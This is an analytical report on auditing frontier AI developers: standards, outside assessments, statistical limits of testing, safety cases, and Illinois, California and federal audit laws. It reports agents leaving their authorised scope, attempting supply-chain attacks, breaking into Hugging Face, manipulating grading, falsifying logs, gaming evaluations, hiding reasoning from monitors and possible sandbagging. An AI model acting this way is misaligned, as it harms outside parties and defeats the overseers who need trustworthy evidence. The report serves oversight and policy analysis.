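Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the NIST profile. Because the profile is a list of vague suggestions, a court may have to decide what substantial compliance means.

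NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works on testing advanced models. Under its earlier name, it drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, which recommends that developers anticipate threats, measure the risk and protect their model weights. A January 2026 draft from CAISI recommends practices for choosing and running automated benchmark tests of language models, and for analysing and reporting the results.

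The benchmark guidance could help an auditor judge a developer's evidence. If a developer reports that its model scored 92% on a test of 200 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that the model beats a competitor's that scored 90%. Even with better reporting, the auditor would still need to know what score is safe enough.

NIST can supply more reliable measurements when a task is narrow. It compared facial recognition models in 2019 and found the highest rates of false matches for Black women, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. Everyone can agree that matching two different people is an error, but there is no such agreement about when a chatbot's explanation of computer security becomes too helpful to a criminal.

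### The VET AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), S. 2615, would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines specifically for AI checks, both by companies themselves and by outsiders. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced the bipartisan bill on 31 July 2025. According to Capito's office, companies currently make claims about their training, safety tests and risk management without any independent verification.

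The bill's 2024 version, reproduced in AGORA's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), would have given NIST a year to write guidelines on data quality, privacy, harm to individuals, documentation and governance. NIST would also have recommended how often to do checks, what qualifications assessors need, and the minimum information and technical resources a company should give them. That last recommendation would have been especially useful because current laws and bills mostly leave auditors to argue about what is "necessary".

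The 2024 version required an outside check to be done by an unaffiliated and financially independent party. This assessor could verify a company's claims about how a system works or look for serious errors in its testing and governance. An advisory committee would have studied how other fields license and accredit assessors, and the Commerce Department whether enough competent AI assessors exist. The 2025 bill keeps the guidelines, committee and study, according to Capito's office.

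Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't require anyone to have an audit, and the guidelines might again lack pass marks. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) gives that date as 3 January 2027.

### International and accounting standards

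ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. It requires the organisation to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct faults. An auditor who finds that a company never did the required risk assessment should record a nonconformity, and a serious nonconformity can prevent certification.

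Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company defines which activities its certificate covers, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and decides which of the standard's listed controls apply, though it has to justify leaving any out. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate is evidence about Anthropic's management procedures, but it doesn't establish that a particular Claude model is hard to misuse.

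ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. This should make certificates more consistent, but auditors still apply the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, which include no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Accountants' attestation standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion, but the criteria must come from elsewhere. The IAASB's standard requires those criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results.

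Accountants should therefore refuse to give an opinion on whether a developer "manages risk responsibly" unless somebody defines the phrase. Facebook's 61 controls were specific enough to test, but PwC gave a favourable opinion even though Facebook had a serious privacy failure. Completeness and neutrality matter as much as precision, and they are harder to judge when the company being audited helps to write the criteria.

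### Common standards without frozen ones

Common standards would let customers compare audits and would make it harder for a company to replace an inconvenient criterion, as Facebook did. They would also make voluntary guidance more enforceable. The FTC would have a much clearer deception case against a company that falsely advertised that its model had passed a specific NIST test than against one that claimed to "follow" the current framework.

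A weak standard could become permanent. New York's bias auditors still have to use median scores, despite researchers' objections in 2023. For frontier models, a fixed set of test questions could leak into training data or become too easy within months, but companies would still have a reason to defend it, especially if passing protected them in court.

Politics can also change a standard. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. If developers set the standards instead, competitors that agree on limits may break antitrust law. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

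The best compromise is to keep the rules for auditors stable and revise the tests often. A lasting standard could require auditors to examine the version of a system that customers use, gather their own evidence and report any serious danger that the tests don't cover. A technical body could review the test cases and thresholds every year, keeping the old ones in force until it publishes replacements. Companies should have to meet at least those thresholds, and auditors should also hold them to any stricter promises they have made.

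## How much do today's outside assessments of frontier models establish?

Outside assessors have documented frontier models doing dangerous things nobody asked them to do, but they have not established that any frontier model is safe, and their current methods could not. Most assessors see a small part of a company's work for a few days or weeks, and the company has a large say in which part.

### Who tests frontier models, and on what terms

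Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only query a model, as a customer can. These evaluators mainly measured what models could do or tended to do, and seldom looked at safeguards or a company's decision-making. Companies often updated their systems without letting anyone reassess them. Some system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

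Government institutes often get more access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks, which only one earlier model had done. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks.

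Capability tests like these establish only a minimum for what a model can do, because a model that fails an attack might succeed with more time or better tools. AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it raised the limit on the computing power they could use, so a finding of "no dangerous capability" means little unless the limit is reported with it. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats can score well without the skill the test was supposed to measure.

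Some of AISI's most useful results were accidental. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In 19 of them (16%), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to AISI's technical paper as quoted by Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people use, which is known as a supply-chain attack. These attempts failed, and AISI, which published the incident itself, knew of no resulting harm.

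The 16% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use because it comes from two hacking challenges. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI also urged caution because the tested configurations were not on sale.

AISI then tested for this behaviour in simulations and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

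By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be correct, because the tests differed. But customers would not have known about the conflict if OpenAI had been the only tester.

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

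Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the risk of AI agents starting rogue deployments. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to stop it. METR expected the second conclusion to weaken within months.

METR's public report did not need the companies' approval, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. The companies could still redact or anonymise their own private information, and any of them could have left the project without the public knowing. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. Readers can reasonably rely on METR's findings, but the absence of a criticism is not evidence that there was nothing to criticise.

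### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

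1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. It formally began on 26 June, but almost all the material the researchers reviewed came from 7 July or later. The review therefore excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. An auditor would need to examine all three before concluding that the company had the problem under control.

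Within those limits the access was good. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So METR could read what the agents had done, but couldn't rerun them under different instructions to find out why.

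The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference matters for prevention because a company that thinks its agents wanted the answers will lock up the answers, which won't stop agents that are trying to manipulate the grading.

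The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but extra visits gave the researchers a broader selection of evidence and made their findings much more reliable. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, including some they already had. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimated that their transcripts covered just over 90% of the relevant activity.

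METR's conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain than its counts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. The reading agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making that clear. METR found no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. Having another company's model reread a sample of transcripts would have been a useful check.

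The attacking agents could also tamper with the evidence, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. METR found no larger falsification but could not rule it out, partly because the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems after the period it was allowed to study. Auditors of AI agents therefore have to consider that the agents might alter the evidence, just as financial auditors worry that managers will alter the books.

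OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

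Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of the report, which was posted there as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that no other industry would call such a review independent, and wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have. Another thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's account.

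The review deserves considerable trust as an account of what the agents did, because the researchers had raw records and checked how complete they were. It provides almost no assurance about OpenAI's safety since then. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers safeguards and prevention, before publication or check its claims, though OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The arrangement was also voluntary, and Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting.

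### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the audit can catch | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for weeks or a few months, with some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company says |
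| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months, with logs, records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, and policies that staff don't follow | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities, over several years, with full access to its models | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
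| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, including the computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

The main change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that auditors gather and check evidence directly instead of reading the company's evidence. For example, an AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, which can catch honest mistakes as well as selective reporting. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some of the model's published scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the tests wrongly.

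AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to rule out things such as a secret model with its safeguards removed. The auditor would need to account for the company's use of computing power, but the company controls the logs. AAL-3 therefore requires cryptographic records that show which training runs took place. AAL-4 also requires hardware that produces proof of what it has run, and physical tests of sample chips for tampering. These tools are immature. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that protects both the auditor's tests and the company's model, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

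The necessary institutions are missing too. AAL-3 would need several accredited auditors with authority to examine any decision, funding from outside the company, and an oversight body that could inspect the audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that somebody create an accreditation programme. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the first standard from a new forum of AI evaluators an early "bronze standard".

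The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year. It suggests late 2027 as a possible date for AAL-4 if large investments begin soon. For now, it recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The recent assessments don't fit this scale neatly, because the levels describe audits of companies and most assessors answered narrower questions. These placements are therefore matters of judgment:

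- **AISI's tests of Astra: below AAL-1.** AISI measured the model's behaviour in simulations and did not judge OpenAI's practices, so its results are evidence that an auditor could use.
- **METR's Frontier Risk Report: AAL-1.** It covered more of each company than AAL-1 requires, including internal use and monitoring. However, METR relied heavily on information that the companies chose to share.
- **METR's Hugging Face investigation: AAL-1 at most.** The raw records and staff interviews resemble AAL-2 evidence, but six days is short even for AAL-1, and most of OpenAI's safety practices were out of scope.

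When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The checklist is a sensible way to find innocent problems, such as a test of the wrong version, but it relies on trust, because a company willing to deceive METR could have given false answers.

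### What a clean test result proves

An honest company's model may fail in use even after passing every test. With 95% confidence, *n* trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. An agent that does a million tasks a month could therefore pass 300 trials and still fail 10,000 times a month.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 dangerous requests and rewords each one ten times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the evaluator has effectively run 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

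The trials must also resemble real use. If the evaluator never tested a kind of task that makes up 5% of real use, 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about it. In the worst case, the model fails at all of those tasks, and its overall failure rate is about 5.1%. More trials of the same kind would barely reduce that figure.

Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI reported that in one set of automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. This was a large improvement on Sol's 96.23%. But if each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts.

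### When the model recognises the test

The calculation breaks down further if a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the trials and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then only *p*(1 − *r*), and the limit on its real failure rate rises to about 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]:

| Share of trials the model recognises | Limit after 300 clean trials | Limit after 3,000 clean trials |
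|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 99% | 99% | 10% |

If the model recognises every trial, clean results can't limit its failure rate in real use, however many there are. The evaluator rarely knows *r*, the share of trials the model recognises, but there is good evidence that it isn't zero. In April 2026, AISI put an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together some of the institute's research activities. An agent that can do this can probably work out that it is being evaluated.

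OpenAI searches its models' chains of thought for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. This search can detect only the awareness that a model writes down. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to state that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI told readers to consider the alignment results alongside the evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

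In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The same approach would provide weaker evidence about Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also underperform undetected when OpenAI told it to avoid being caught, but this doesn't show that it tends to do so without such instructions. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

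False beliefs about a test can change a model's behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and they put great effort into defeating this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not used any such check.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. AISI did not know how far Mythos 5 understood that the people it targeted in July were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, its behaviour might overstate the danger in ordinary use.

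Testing models on realistic work is one partial remedy. OpenAI ran Astra through more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and recorded about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for Sol. A model should find such tasks harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, although the count still depends on the monitor detecting the misbehaviour. An outside assessor could add secret tasks of the same kind and check by hand a sample of those the monitor did not flag.

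### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test can establish safety, so an auditor needs a way to combine tests with other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It breaks a specific claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each.

The simplest safety case is that a model can't cause the harm in question. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI can't use that argument for Astra, which it rates at its highest level of cyber capability. It has to argue instead that the model won't misuse its abilities and that other safeguards will stop it if it tries, and both claims are harder to test than a lack of capability.

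Here is an invented case for letting a company's staff use such an agent:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unauthorised attack in at most one task in 1,000 | 3,000 clean trials on realistic tasks | The agent recognised the trials |
| Monitoring stops at least 99% of attempts | Staged attacks that the monitor had not seen before | The agent hides its intentions better in real attacks |
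| Agents cannot help each other to evade the controls | Separate sandboxes and tests of the barriers between them | The agents find a way to communicate |

If the first two claims are true and the failures are independent, at most 10 tasks in a million lead to an attack that nobody stops. But if the agent misbehaves only when it has found a way to avoid the monitor, the monitoring adds nothing, and the figure could be 1,000 in a million. An auditor should therefore spend as much effort on how the claims depend on each other as on each claim. OpenAI's finding that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors is directly relevant to whether the failures are independent.

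The company usually writes its own safety case, so it can choose a persuasive argument over a complete one. Facebook's privacy assertions had the same problem. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of the case, and at AAL-3 they would directly verify every important part. Auditors should also check whether the company left out evidence against its main claim, and ask its staff what they think is most likely to go wrong.

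Developers can also monitor the stated assumptions during a test and stop it if one fails. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from each other, but they began using their main message board on 8 July and started attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. If OpenAI had monitored for contact between agents and made isolation a condition for continuing the test, it could have had more than two days to stop them before the attack.

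## Which laws call for audits of frontier developers?

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to have independent audits, and the requirement starts in 2028. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. New York's legislators dropped an audit clause from their bill. A bill in Congress would create two kinds of federal audit and override the state laws. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own rules. The federal bill and a set of proposals in California would also have outsiders judge whether the company's rules are good enough.

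### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk.

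From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally.

The act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

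- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

An Illinois audit will therefore have little to do with biased hiring or addiction to chatbots.

The audit duty also starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires the company to follow its framework, publish a report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

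Other sections contain the duties to report critical safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers. A company could therefore pass its audit in a year when it illegally failed to report an incident, unless it had promised in its framework to report such incidents.

The auditor must write a report that covers:

- whether the company "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the company could comply better
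- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power
- the audit's methods and evidence, the people who worked on it, and their conflicts of interest

Whether a company has "substantially" complied is a matter of judgment. A company that ran 19 of the 20 tests it promised might qualify, but probably not if it skipped the test for biological weapons.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them. State officials may ask for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too. The act therefore guarantees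 the full report only to the auditor and the company. This is a serious weakness, because officials can't easily tell whether a redaction hides an important finding.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations. A bad audit report isn't a violation by itself, although it could be good evidence of one. The act doesn't let the state stop a release, and private individuals can't sue under it.

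These penalties are small for a large company. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, and it is about the same as the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply.

### Could a weak framework pass?

A weak framework could pass an audit, because the act lists the subjects a framework must address but doesn't set minimum safeguards. Suppose Company A promises to withhold any model that helps with more than 1% of test requests for malware, while Company B promises only that a senior manager will review the test results. Both test the same model, find that it helps with 3% of the requests, and release it. The auditor should report that Company A broke its framework and that Company B complied, provided its manager reviewed the results.

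Company A could also have avoided the problem by changing its framework first. The act gives a company 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it, so Company A could have raised its limit from 1% to 5%, released the model the next day, and explained the change weeks later.

The act does make weak frameworks easier to see. Company B can't leave out cyber risks altogether, and customers and journalists can compare its vague promise with Company A's. The auditor will also examine internal controls at both companies. But the act requires only recommendations about compliance from the auditor, who doesn't have to say whether releasing the model was reasonable.

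A compliance audit is still useful for catching a company that makes good promises and quietly breaks them, but it shouldn't be advertised as a finding that the company's models are safe.

### Disclosure without audits in California and New York

Illinois based its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but according to Latham & Watkins, neither California's law nor New York's has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. New York legislators dropped an audit clause from their bill.

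Under the shared template, a company must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The requirement may embarrass some companies into hiring evaluators, but readers still have to trust each company's description of what the evaluators did.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

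The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status. Applicants must show that they have the necessary expertise and submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

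SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an independent verification organization or have an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A company might still want an audit to reassure customers or help defend itself in court.

That help in court is much weaker than the protection McNerney first proposed. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

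Under the final law, the fact that a company was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer, the developer can point to its audit, but the court must weigh it against the other evidence. The hospital's lawyers will also want to know what the auditor found.

This benefit is modest, because a court might have considered the audit anyway. But the final version is better, because a presumption of reasonable care would have given companies a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

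An earlier version of the law also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final definition covers only audits of the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. IVOs must still show that they can assess risk, but the law doesn't require any developer to let them do so.

### The governor's order and the November proposals

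On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up this work. The order made the deadline for the IVO criteria eight months earlier, 1 May 2027, and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

The order also asked experts to consider stronger laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four proposals:

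1. Frontier developers would host an IVO in their labs for regular audits.
2. An IVO would check the safety documents that developers already have to file.
3. Developers would need a "kill switch" for their models, and an IVO would keep checking that it works.
4. The legal definition of a critical safety incident would include loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The four expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The most important recommendation for auditing is that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Under specific enough state standards, Company B could fail even if it kept its vague promise.

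The recommendations go beyond audits. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model. Large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and they would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state could limit the use of AI to design new AI, and companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would also license auditors and might assign them to companies.

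Most of this would need new legislation, and Newsom is about to leave office. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that in early December Newsom was planning another order, which would let agencies start preparing for new AI rules before they pass. That could save months if the legislature acts, but agencies can't enforce the rules until then.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

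The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set up both a compliance audit and a broader judgment of safety. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

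The agency in charge would be the Department of Commerce, where a new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules and license IVOs. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold for frontier models as Illinois but sorts their developers by both revenue and spending on AI development over three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Check required |
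|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

The compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one. The auditor would report whether the company substantially complied with its own framework. But the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a very weak framework could break the law. Those requirements don't exist yet, and the bill lets the Under Secretary decide how strict to make them.

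The federal auditor would also have clearer access rights than one in Illinois, covering records, staff and systems as well as "materials". The bill requires the company to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, but another clause mentions access only to a redacted version of the audit report. Congress should fix that inconsistency before passing the bill.

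Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that was 30 days late with its audit could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The IVO would have a harder task. It would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would work continuously and report at least every six months:

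1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

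The bill also requires an IVO to report within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new abilities. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO couldn't block a release by itself, but the Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

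### How safe is acceptable?

Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if it is "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This standard applies to results rather than promises, but an auditor would struggle to use it.

Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion of benefits a year, and the catastrophe that worries the auditor would cost $10 trillion. If the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 2%, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance for an event that has never happened, so two careful IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

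The standard also allows more risk when the benefits are larger. Many people would object to a 0.5% annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster however much the model earned, especially because the company would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. The Under Secretary could reduce both problems by using the minimum requirements for assessments to set maximum risks for particular dangers.

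The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This would give auditors a very large advantage in court, compared with the small one SB 813 might give developers.

### What the federal bill would override

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement before the first audits or soon after them.

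California could probably keep SB 813, since it doesn't impose duties on developers. The November proposal for mandatory testing would be at risk. The proposed state shutdown power is harder to classify, because it isn't mainly about transparency, audits or reporting. States could also keep rules for deployers, laws that protect children from AI, and general laws that don't target AI developers.

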